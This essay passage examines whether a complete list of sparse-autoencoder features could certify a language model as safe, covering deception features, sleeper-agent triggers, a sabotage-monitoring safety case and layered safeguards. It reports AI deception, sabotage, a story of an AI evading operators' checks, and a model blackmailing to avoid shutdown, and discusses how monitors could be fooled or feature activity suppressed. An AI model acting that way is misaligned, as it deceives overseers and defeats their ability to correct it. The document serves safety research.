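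"Projecting Assumptions" recommends choosing a sparse autoencoder design that matches how the model arranges its features. The paper bases its own design, SpaDE, on two properties that earlier research had found in some features, and says that a full account of the arrangement is still lacking. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the next design would find still more features.

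## Would a complete list show whether a model is dangerous?

Suppose researchers agree on what a feature is, a dictionary contains every feature of a model, and every label is true. The certificate then depends on its last two premises. One is that no feature is dangerous and the model uses none of them dangerously. The other is that everything the model does comes from its features and how its weights combine them.

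Some critics argue that a model can have knowledge or goals without having a feature for them. Others argue that harmless features can combine to produce dangerous behaviour that nobody would notice by reading the list.

### Some features or all features

The argument that a list of features can miss part of what a model has learned comes mainly from Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way.

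Smith thought the weak claim had good evidence because researchers keep finding such directions, including one that makes a model refuse requests. More examples do little to support the strong claim, because a tool that looks only for directions will find only directions, whatever else the network contains.

Smith also identifies a separate assumption, monosemanticity, that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. This assumption could be false even if the strong claim is true. For example, a network might use a direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. The counter would have a specific function, but it would correspond to nothing in the input or output text, so a reader could understand it only by understanding the procedure it belongs to.

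Enumerative safety needs both the strong claim and monosemanticity. Together they imply that a large enough list of features describes the whole model in terms people can understand. If the strong claim is false, a complete list of directions isn't a complete description of the model. A defender could make the list complete again by widening the definition of a feature to cover whatever the directions leave out. But some items on the list might then be behaviors of the entire network, which a reviewer can't inspect one at a time.

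### Knowledge and goals without a feature

Smith's main argument against the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the idea that a system can compute only with what it explicitly represents. An explicit representation is a separate item inside the system that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet. A tacit representation is knowledge, or a goal, that shows in how the whole system behaves, though no separate item stands for it.

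To move a knight in chess, a player must at some point rely on a mechanism that produces a legal move without consulting a description of it. If the player consults a mental picture of the board, something still has to find a legal move on that picture, which is more or less the original problem. Adding an explicit rule about how knights move wouldn't solve it, because something would still have to read the rule and apply it to this position. If applying a rule always required another explicit rule, the player would never move.

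This regress shows that explicit representation has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show where. In a neural network, it could stop at operations as simple as multiplying a number by a weight. A defender of the certificate can accept that, because the last premise includes the weights as well as the features. The argument undermines the certificate only if something as large as a goal or a strategy can be tacit.

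Smith's examples suggest that the reason for a program's decision can be spread across its computation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave a higher expected value to the positions after A. No single item in the program contains the reason A is better, because it is spread over everything the search visited. This search is ordinary code outside the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. Smith uses the example only to show that such computation exists.

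A bacterium behaves in ways that help it leave descendants, and does so quite effectively, but nothing inside it stands for that goal. Reproduction is the combined effect of many separate behaviours. Saying that the bacterium doesn't represent the goal would not make it any worse at pursuing it.

A reviewer could read a complete list of features and still miss a harmful behaviour that many of them produce together. Suppose a shopping assistant has 50 small habits, such as listing the newest product first or mentioning the warranty, and each one makes a customer one percentage point more likely to buy the more expensive of two products. If the effects add up, they could raise that chance from 25% to 75%. Every label on the list would be true and none would be alarming, but no entry would describe pushing customers towards expensive products.

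A model may also not have formed a dangerous plan yet when the reviewer examines it. Evan Hubinger has compared a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power to a factory-cleaning robot, which need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model likewise need not have a plan for seizing power, but the lack of a plan doesn't show what either would do if the situation arose.

Smith accepts in a footnote that even a tacit process has to end in a decision, which researchers might be able to read. Some variable in AlphaZero presumably corresponds to choosing move A over move B. But that variable represents only the decision, which anyone can see on the board, and not the reasons for it. In a language model, a variable for "answer no" would not show whether "no" was a lie.

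A better reply is that many important things do turn out to be explicit, and the refusal direction is the standard example. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Eleni Angelou and Smith call this a simple correspondence, meaning that one internal variable matches one description of the model's state of mind, in this case that it has decided to refuse. They doubt that strategic deception must work the same way. Calling a model deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, and nobody has shown how such descriptions relate to a network's algorithms in general. The network might build deception out of simpler states or implement it in several overlapping ways. Deception might also emerge from the whole system, like the "gliders" that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulation whose rules cover only single cells and their neighbours.

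They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organised, so a complete list of buildings would not include it. In a comment on the post, Smith agreed that some of the states that matter for safety may well have simple correspondences, and objected only to assuming that all of them do. The dispute is therefore about whether deception in a language model has a simple correspondence, as refusal does, or depends on how many parts are organised, as a university does.

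There is little direct evidence either way. None of these examples of tacit representation comes from inside a language model, and one reader of Smith's essay wondered whether anyone could build even a toy network that represents something only tacitly. The same reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a network that violates the strong claim from one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function in the computation but didn't fit the one-direction model would count against the claim, and pointed to the circles that Engels and colleagues had found. A circle of weekdays is evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it is still an explicit representation, so it doesn't show that anything is tacit.

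In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thinks the regress probably always ruled out any version that includes monosemanticity, because saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it doesn't explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith thought it was easier to defend a version in which directions are the model's internal format, whatever those directions mean, but still doubted it.

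The review also notes that far fewer researchers now hold the strong view, and that researchers still find sparse autoencoders useful for exploring and debugging models. That isn't enough for a certificate, which needs the strong claim to be true of the particular model being certified, and the evidence so far doesn't support that.

### Harmless features in harmful combinations

A complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is dangerous, even if every step of its computation used explicit features with plain meanings. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that enumerative safety was doomed from the start, mainly because features are neither good nor bad in themselves. A model with a feature that is active on pictures of guns might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a dangerous gun. Segerie compared features to atoms, whose individual properties are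 a poor guide to whether a substance made from them is dangerous.

Safety researchers worry mostly about high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Segerie expected situational awareness to consist of ordinary parts, such as the date, the location and the user's needs. A reviewer could not object to any of these, and removing them would make the product worse.

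Angelou and Smith break down strategic deception in a similar way. They think it probably requires models of the world, oneself and the user, along with the pursuit of long-term goals and the ability to hide one's reasoning. A good tutor also needs models of at least the world and the student. A complete list for almost any capable assistant would therefore contain many of the components of deception.

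*Deep Deceptiveness*, by Nate Soares, describes how such ingredients might combine. In the story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and human operators delay the long ones while they check them. Its developers have trained it never to think about avoiding the checks. It notices only that some messages take longer, translates the delays into an abstract planning problem, and finds that it should send a dozen short requests first and wait for a particular weekday. Looking for patterns in delays and restating a hard problem in another form are both useful, and neither is deceptive by itself. Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific. It shows that such a combination is conceivable, but not how often real models would produce one.

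Segerie also pointed out that researchers had already automatically labeled the neurons of vision models, and that this had not changed how people try to make those models safer. This is weaker evidence, because those lists covered neurons, many of which were hard to label simply, and nobody claimed the lists were complete.

Elhage and colleagues had conceded part of Segerie's main point in their footnote about circuits. They expected any capable model to have features for deceptive behaviour, so the claim to check was that such features take no part in certain circuits. If $R(f)$ means "feature $f$ represents deceptive behaviour" and $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the circuits in question, the claim is

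$$\forall f\,\big(R(f) \rightarrow f \notin X \cup Y \cup Z\big)$$

This is a much better claim to certify. A model that can explain how a confidence trick works would pass as long as the relevant features stay out of, say, the circuits that determine what it tells the user about its own actions. But somebody has to choose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which requires an idea of what could go wrong. This claim therefore offers much less hope of finding dangers nobody had thought of. It also doesn't cover deception that arises from features with innocent labels, as in Soares's story.

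### How many combinations there are

To catch dangers that nobody has thought of, a reviewer would have to look at combinations without knowing in advance which ones matter. A million features make about 500 billion pairs, and the number of triples is

$$ \binom{10^6}{3} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}$$

A program that checked a billion combinations per second would finish the pairs in about eight minutes and the triples in about five years. Groups of four would take more than a million years, and a circuit may well involve dozens of features. Reading the list of single features would not reveal even a simple case like the red triangles, which were dangerous only as a pair.

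Most of these combinations probably never interact, which would make the task much smaller. If each feature connected strongly to only 100 later features, there would be 100 million connections to check, and 10 billion chains of three features instead of $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ triples. A computer could check that many, though it would be a lot of work.

Superposition makes it harder to tell which strong connections are meaningful. Because the directions overlap slightly, a weight that responds to one feature also responds slightly to many others, so almost every pair of features has some connection. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, writing in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, call these accidental connections interference weights and want to separate them from the real ones. They think safety researchers can probably ignore most interference weights, but are not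 fully convinced. They also suggest that this may be the pivotal question for analysing the mechanisms of a whole network. If interference sometimes matters, a reviewer who ignores all the accidental connections could miss a dangerous one.

### What defenders of interpretability reply

Lucius Bushnaq debated Segerie in public in September 2023 and accepted much of the criticism. He didn't expect to find a "lying component" in a network. He thought a model would more likely have general skills for predicting and dealing with people, which it could use for lying among other things. He also thought most interpretability researchers were looking at the wrong units. He compared this to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking which one belongs to the web browser, when the useful step is to work back from the transistors to the program.

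Bushnaq believed that such a program exists because networks work well on data they have never seen, even when they have more parameters than training examples. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, would fit its training text and then fail on anything new. GPT-3 does not fail on new text, so Bushnaq reasoned that its algorithm must have a much shorter description than its weights. Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that nothing guarantees people could understand the short description. He added that a function that responds to guns could still be used for either self-defence or attack.

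If Bushnaq is right, researchers might one day understand a model well enough to know what it would do. But this defence of interpretability gives up the idea of clearing a model one feature at a time. Researchers would instead judge whether the model is dangerous by understanding its whole algorithm, and listing its features would be only a step towards that.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, Dmitry Vaintrob also grants that listing and understanding everything is probably too hard and would take too many resources. Vaintrob hopes it will be unnecessary because of scale separation, which is common in physics. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its crystals, since these affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. A language model might similarly have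 low-level mechanisms for matching names and separate high-level ones for reasoning or deceiving. If only a few high-level behaviours are active for each token, checking every token for deception could take very little compute.

Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't consider it more than 50% likely. That is enough for his purpose, which is to refute the claim that interpretability can't help in any realistic future. But to certify a model, someone would have to show that the scales separate in that model and that deception belongs to the upper one, which Vaintrob admits may be hard to prove.

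Segerie later softened his position in a review of his own critique. He wrote that the success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him, that he may have been wrong about whether listing features is feasible, and that enumerative safety could be an endgame for interpretability. But he still didn't see how to turn a list into a safety argument. A feature for sycophancy, or flattering the user, might only help the model recognise sycophancy in other people's writing. This problem would remain even if the list were complete. His other example, which concerns incomplete lists, was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears. He expected that a dictionary trained on text without the trigger would contain no feature for the hidden behaviour.

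### Whether a label predicts what a feature does

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. That label can be accurate without describing how the feature affects the model's output, which a reviewer needs to know to judge whether the model is dangerous.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave dictionary entries from every layer of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that an entry's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the entry's strongest activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how far the model's predictions move towards the 20 tokens when the researchers strengthen the entry. Few entries scored highly on both. Input scores were high mainly in the early layers, and output scores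 mainly in the late ones.

One entry in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", so it would be easy to label. Strengthening it had no effect at first, then produced a sentence about a teacher, and finally made the model repeat the word "school". Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting an entry, and it worked two to three times better when Arad and colleagues discarded entries with low output scores. But a low output score doesn't prove that an entry is harmless. Input and output scores were both low in the middle layers, where entries may act on later features instead of directly on the next word.

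Anthropic researchers Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported a closer comparison in May 2026. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two entries that were both active on "green", with similar activating examples and similar promoted words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second entry concerned the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that entry changed the answer to the code for blue.

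They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike entries, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5. With only the activating examples, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each entry promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The researchers chose hard groups on purpose, so the test doesn't show that ordinary labels are this poor, but a reviewer is likely to face such groups in the cases that matter. The same researchers found several entries related to desperation and strengthened each one in a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid shutdown by blackmail. Only one of these entries made the model blackmail someone.

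Better statistics on when features are active would not solve the problem, according to Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Let $F(x)$ be the model's output as a function of its activations $x$. Take a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between the activations that researchers have observed, let $x_1$ be one of those observations, and define

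$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed $x$, so the two functions fit the observations equally well. But adding a vector $u$ to the activations has effects on the two outputs that differ by $\zeta^{\top}u$. Unless $u$ is a linear combination of observed differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this number take any value, so the observations alone can't determine how large the effect of adding $u$ is, or even whether it raises or lowers the output.

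Researchers who have the model can do better by calculating its gradient, which measures how quickly the output responds to small changes in the activations. Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of model and dictionary by removing one entry at a time. In cases where the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 91 to 97% of the time, compared with only 17 to 35% for the statistical relation between the entry and the output. The statistical method probably did worse than a coin toss in part because it often predicts no change. It looks only at the last token of the prompt, and some entries are active only on earlier tokens.

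A reviewer can measure what a feature does instead of relying on its label. But each measurement applies only to the prompts tested, and a feature that has no effect on the model's answer about the colour of grass may decide its answer to another question. To certify the model, the reviewer would need to know each feature's effect for every possible input, and listing features was supposed to avoid having to check every input.

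Measurements of features can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy network with known features, and one kind of dictionary recovered their directions with perfect precision. The paper still treats this as a correlation until someone has intervened on each direction. In one check, a learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature. Pushing along it had exactly zero effect because the network's ReLU cut off the result, so a careless tester would have concluded that the feature did nothing.

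Steering a model more strongly with an entry can also reveal behaviour that the entry's label doesn't mention. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined entries labelled as disclaimers in which a chatbot says it is an AI. Under steering, these entries switched to producing a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide evidence on the other side. They labelled dictionary entries for Gemma 2 by matching the entries' activity to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They found the chosen entries "surprisingly causal" of their labels, even when they selected entries only by how well their activity matched the tags. Careful labels can therefore predict what an entry does. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each run, and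 most of the tags name topics. A certificate needs every label to predict what its entry does, including labels for strategies and goals.

"Deception" labels, which matter most for safety, have so far been little help in detecting or preventing lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying helped them win, and models from every family tested lied. Entries that automatic methods had labelled "deception" were rarely active during these lies, and steering more than 100 deception-related entries didn't prevent the lying. This could mean that the labels were wrong, that the dictionaries lacked the relevant features, or that the models had no single feature for lying. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A complete and correctly labelled list would solve the first two problems, but not the third.

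Using a complete list to tell whether a model is dangerous would require a reliable test of whether an entry labelled "deception" is labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples for such a test, because they can seldom say with confidence whether a model was being deceptive or honest. A model trained to always say that the sky is green says something false every time, but it isn't strategically deceiving anyone. To distinguish such false statements from strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the list.

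## Would an almost complete list support a weaker guarantee?

Every feature list for a large model so far is incomplete. A developer might therefore list 99% of a model's features, check those, and claim 99% of the assurance a complete list would give.

The figure of 99% depends on how we define a feature, because the definition determines how many features there are and how many are missing. In the example of the coloured shapes, if the features are the three colours and the three shapes, a list that lacks "red" has five of the six, or 83%. If each combination of colour and shape is a feature, the same omission removes three of the nine, and the list covers 67%.

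Even if everyone agreed on how to count features, it would matter which ones were missing. If a model had exactly one dangerous feature and the missing 1% were a random sample, that feature would have a 99% chance of being on the list. But Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries tend to miss concepts that seldom come up, so the missing features will mostly be rare. Some of the most worrying features would be very rare, such as one that responds to a secret trigger phrase, or one that becomes active only when the model has a real chance to seize power. A list could contain 99% of all features and still have almost no chance of including these.

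### Rare features and average error

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its average reconstruction error, and rare features hardly affect an average. Take a feature that is active on one token in a billion and accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations when it is active. Leaving it out adds

$$10^{-9} \times 0.1 = 10^{-10}$$

to the average error, or one part in ten billion. The error floor of about 20% in GPT-4's dictionaries is two billion times as large.

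Training also makes such features less likely to be listed. A sparse autoencoder could use its last entry for this feature, or for a detail that occurs on one token in a thousand and accounts for a thousandth of the variance on those tokens. Capturing the detail would reduce the average error ten thousand times as much, so training favours it.

A developer could check the largest error on any single token instead of the average error. This would help only if the sample included a token on which the rare feature was active, and a sample of a million tokens has about a one in a thousand chance of including one. Even then, the token might not stand out, because omitting the feature leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, which is less than the error on a typical token.

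### What a silent feature proves

Perhaps researchers already know about the dangerous feature, because they found it by ordering the model to misbehave. They can then watch it directly in ordinary tests. If it is active on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

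After a billion tokens with no activation, the bound is about three in a billion. If the model then processes ten trillion tokens for its users, a feature at that rate would be active about 30,000 times. To bring that number below one, the developer would have to test the model on more than 30 trillion tokens, over three times as many as it handles in use.

Tokens from the same text are also not independent. If the billion tokens come from a million documents of a thousand tokens each, it may be safer to count documents. The bound is then three documents in a million. If the model processes ten billion documents in use, that allows for 30,000 documents containing the feature, which could be active many times in each.

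These bounds no longer hold if the model receives different inputs in use. A trigger phrase may never occur in ordinary text, yet someone who knows it can type it every day. Elhage and colleagues rejected accounts of a model that cover only some inputs, and a count of activations also covers only some of them.

Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in use. They agree that this requires the analysis to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and they report two encouraging signs, which they call very preliminary. They trained their dictionaries only on text, but the entries also worked on images. Entries also often responded to both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete examples of it. The entry for security vulnerabilities, for instance, was active on general talk about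 vulnerabilities and on flawed code, so a dictionary trained on text about a danger might also detect the danger when it occurs. Both signs concern entries already in the dictionary, so they don't show whether unfamiliar inputs would also activate features that it lacks.

### A safety case built on watching features

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* offers one possible threshold for a demanding case, which is a total chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates arguments from interpretability as potentially strong but weak to moderate in practice. Even a strong interpretability argument would not rule out that the tools' resolution was too low to show some dangerous reasoning.

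Roger Grosse sketched such an argument for Anthropic in 2024, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or doing AI research on their own. The sketch is hypothetical and concerns sabotage, in which a model deliberately harms the company that runs it or undermines the people overseeing it.

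The developers train a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, on the model's activations. To find entries connected with sabotage, they have another model label the entries, and they note which ones become active when they instruct or push the original model to misbehave. They divide these entries into two groups. Features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, should practically never be active. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. An example is lying, which can be acceptable when a model plays a character in a game.

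The developers monitor these features whenever anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. If high-concern features are active more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

To justify relying on the monitor, the developers experiment on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from doing something dangerous, they take this as evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature. They also adjust features to see whether the model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test. Finally, one team tries to build a misaligned model that another team's methods fail to detect.

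This argument doesn't need a complete list of features. If $F$ is the set of monitored features, it needs

$$\forall s\,\big(\text{sabotage in } s \;\rightarrow\; \text{some } f \in F \text{ is active in } s\big)$$

where $s$ stands for any session with the model. That is still an absence claim, because it rules out every session in which the model commits sabotage while all the monitored features stay silent. Experiments on model organisms can show that some routes to sabotage pass through $F$, but the claim covers all routes.

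A commenter made much the same objection when the sketch appeared on LessWrong as *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The commenter argued that some other combination of features might produce sabotage, the developers might have missed a relevant feature, or the model might use a mechanism nobody would describe as a feature. The commenter also expected the evidence to weaken as models become more intelligent and find more ways to cause harm.

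Another commenter was more optimistic, provided that researchers could find one feature that is necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, without much tuning on those cases. The commenter thought this unlikely. If it happened, they would be more than about 80% confident that the monitor would catch any particular attempt, which would cut the risk at least fivefold if the developers then shut the model down. A fivefold cut reaches 0.25% only if the risk was no more than 1.25% to begin with.

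The number of model organisms also matters. Much of the evidence in the sketch comes from just three, and another commenter guessed that even a monitor that worked on all three would have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in real use. With the same 95% bound as before, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

The model might also learn to suppress a monitored feature. According to the sketch, it is implausible that a model could do this without practice, but a real safety case would have to justify that assumption. One commenter proposed asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models do better.

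### Learning a feature that is almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how the developers would find features of high concern. Under the sketch's rule, these features are almost never active in ordinary use. A dictionary generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, and automatic labelling needs examples of those activations.

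The examples would therefore have to come from somewhere else. Researchers could train the dictionary on an earlier version of the model, before its safety training, and hope that the features carry over. They could record activations while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't produce. They could also steer related features to try to provoke bad behaviour. Asking the model to misbehave probably won't be enough, because a model that is fit for release shouldn't take catastrophic actions even when someone tells it to.

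All these methods assume that a feature learned in one setting will work in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of medium concern are easier because harmless examples exist. A model may activate the same feature for lying when it plays a dishonest car salesman as when it assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe, but researchers would still have to check.

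In reply, one of the people behind the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem and might not be possible. They suggested that developers could instead monitor circuits or use a rule that combines features. For example, the alarm might go off when a feature for intending a harmful plan is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. Such a rule would reduce false alarms, but each exception would also let some real cases go undetected. This alarm would miss a model that planned real harm while writing in a character's voice.

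### Proofs that remain valid despite gaps

The safety case fails if sabotage can use a mechanism that the researchers missed. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a guarantee that doesn't fail in this way. They prove statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ an input, $l$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of inputs. The function $f$ scores the model's answer, in this case giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the formula means that the model's average accuracy is at least $b$.

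The proof assumes the worst about every part of the model that the researchers can't explain. Suppose the part they understand puts the right answer 5 points ahead of the next-best answer, and the rest can change this lead by at most 2 points. The right answer must win, so the proof counts the input as correct. If the researchers can show only that the rest changes the lead by at most 8 points, the proof counts the input as wrong, even if the model gets it right. Less understanding makes $b$ smaller, but the statement stays true.

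Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points and worked out how they solve the task. The attention mechanism, which sets how much each number influences the output, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. The model then copies the number with the most weight.

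They compared proofs that use different amounts of this knowledge:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations to compute it | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| Treat the model's three computational paths separately | 95.31% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |
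| Replace two of the paths' matrices with cheap approximations | 28.3% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters left after the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are applied. Trying every input requires no understanding of the model, but it is feasible only because there are 16.8 million inputs. The second proof takes about four million times less computation, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Proofs that take even less computation give much weaker bounds, because the model doesn't exactly follow the simple algorithm the researchers attribute to it. Even among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the simplification was closer to the real weights.

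None of this requires a definition of a feature or a complete list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it, and cites later papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as examples of this approach.

But a valid bound may be too loose to be useful, and rare dangers need an extremely tight one. The 95.31% guarantee still allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, without identifying which ones. To rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a billion tokens, the bound would have to be within one part in a billion of perfect. The method also needs a formula for the property being guaranteed. Researchers can write one for "outputs the largest number", but Olah did not know how to write one for deliberate deception.

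Scale is a further obstacle, because worst-case error estimates grew quickly even in these models, which have one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices that the model multiplies together, each with a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a real network don't build up like this. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow about a millionfold over 20 layers.

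They suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. This would give much better numbers for large models, but the result would then depend on what the unexplained parts do.

### Running only the part that people understand

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) asks how researchers who find no deception can know they didn't just miss it, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One commenter on the post replied that if people understand 99.9% of a model, they can run that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it.

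This would make the list complete by construction, since the new model would contain nothing else. The developer would then have to show that what remains is still useful, rather than that the missing part is harmless. So far, leaving things out has hurt performance badly. Reconstructing a single layer of GPT-4 made its predictions much poorer. Another commenter said that existing explanations account for more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover.

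People can also run a reconstruction without understanding everything in it. A third commenter pointed out that the labels on a dictionary's entries may not quite match what the entries mean, and that the entries' exact strengths can carry information missing from the labels. Even a model that people understood to 99.9% might consist of a very long list of small rules that each make sense in isolation but have unknown effects when many of them act together.

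### One safeguard among several

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that the field offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal reasoning, so researchers should look inside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a similar hope in an essay that Nanda's post answers. He wrote that if people could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

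Nanda now thinks this argument holds the two approaches to different standards, because it counts the weaknesses of testing a model from outside as fatal but leaves out equally deep problems with looking inside, such as superposition and the errors in the best available tools. Nanda roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither approach to achieve this for AI far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. Nanda is not very confident about this, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make such a breakthrough or inspect every dictionary entry in detail.

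One commenter replied that safety "doesn't require enumerative safety, or anything close to it". The commenter argued that a nearly aligned model will either hide its real goals and pass them on to its successors, or help people align those successors better. Researchers would need to know only whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. An incomplete list might well be enough to measure that. But a model that deceived people only on rare, important occasions would have a low average level of deception, so this measure would have the same weakness as average reconstruction error.

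Nanda's own proposal is to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Others include having a second model read the written reasoning of the first, and setting up situations that tempt a model to reveal bad intentions. If there are three safeguards, each misses 10% of dangerous attempts, and the misses are independent, all three miss only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

of attempts. Together they would reach 99.9%, even though none of them comes close by itself.

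If the safeguards' failures aren't independent, the combined miss rate can be far higher. Suppose that 5% of attempts defeat every safeguard, perhaps because the model knows how all of them work. Each safeguard could still miss 10% of attempts on its own, but together they would miss at least 5%, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness wouldn't lower that minimum. To know how much interpretability adds, a developer therefore needs to find out how often it catches attempts that the other safeguards miss, not just its average success rate.

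There is some reason to expect interpretability to catch attempts that other safeguards miss. Companies train their models hard to sound friendly and honest, as one commenter on Nanda's post observed, so a model's internal activity may be better evidence of its aims than what it says. This advantage would shrink if developers also trained models to suppress the monitored features, but Grosse's sketch rules out such training. Other causes of joint failure are harder to avoid. For instance, if developers test two monitors on the same few model organisms, both may miss a kind of misbehaviour that none of those models showed.

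Anthropic originally planned to base its first full assessment of sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4, on three largely independent arguments. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), these were that the model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that people would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. The evidence about its intentions was fairly good, but could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context pushed it out of its normal character. Anthropic also lacked some of the infrastructure it needed to catch and stop sabotage reliably.

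In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and combined a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

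## Which safety uses work with an incomplete list?

Most people who look inside models for safety reasons want to find a problem, work out its cause, or notice when it happens again. An incomplete list can be enough for these uses because they need only one well-supported finding, and gaps in the list may hide other findings without making that one false. A safety certificate does need a complete list, as does a monitor meant to catch every act of sabotage.

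### Finding what nobody was looking for

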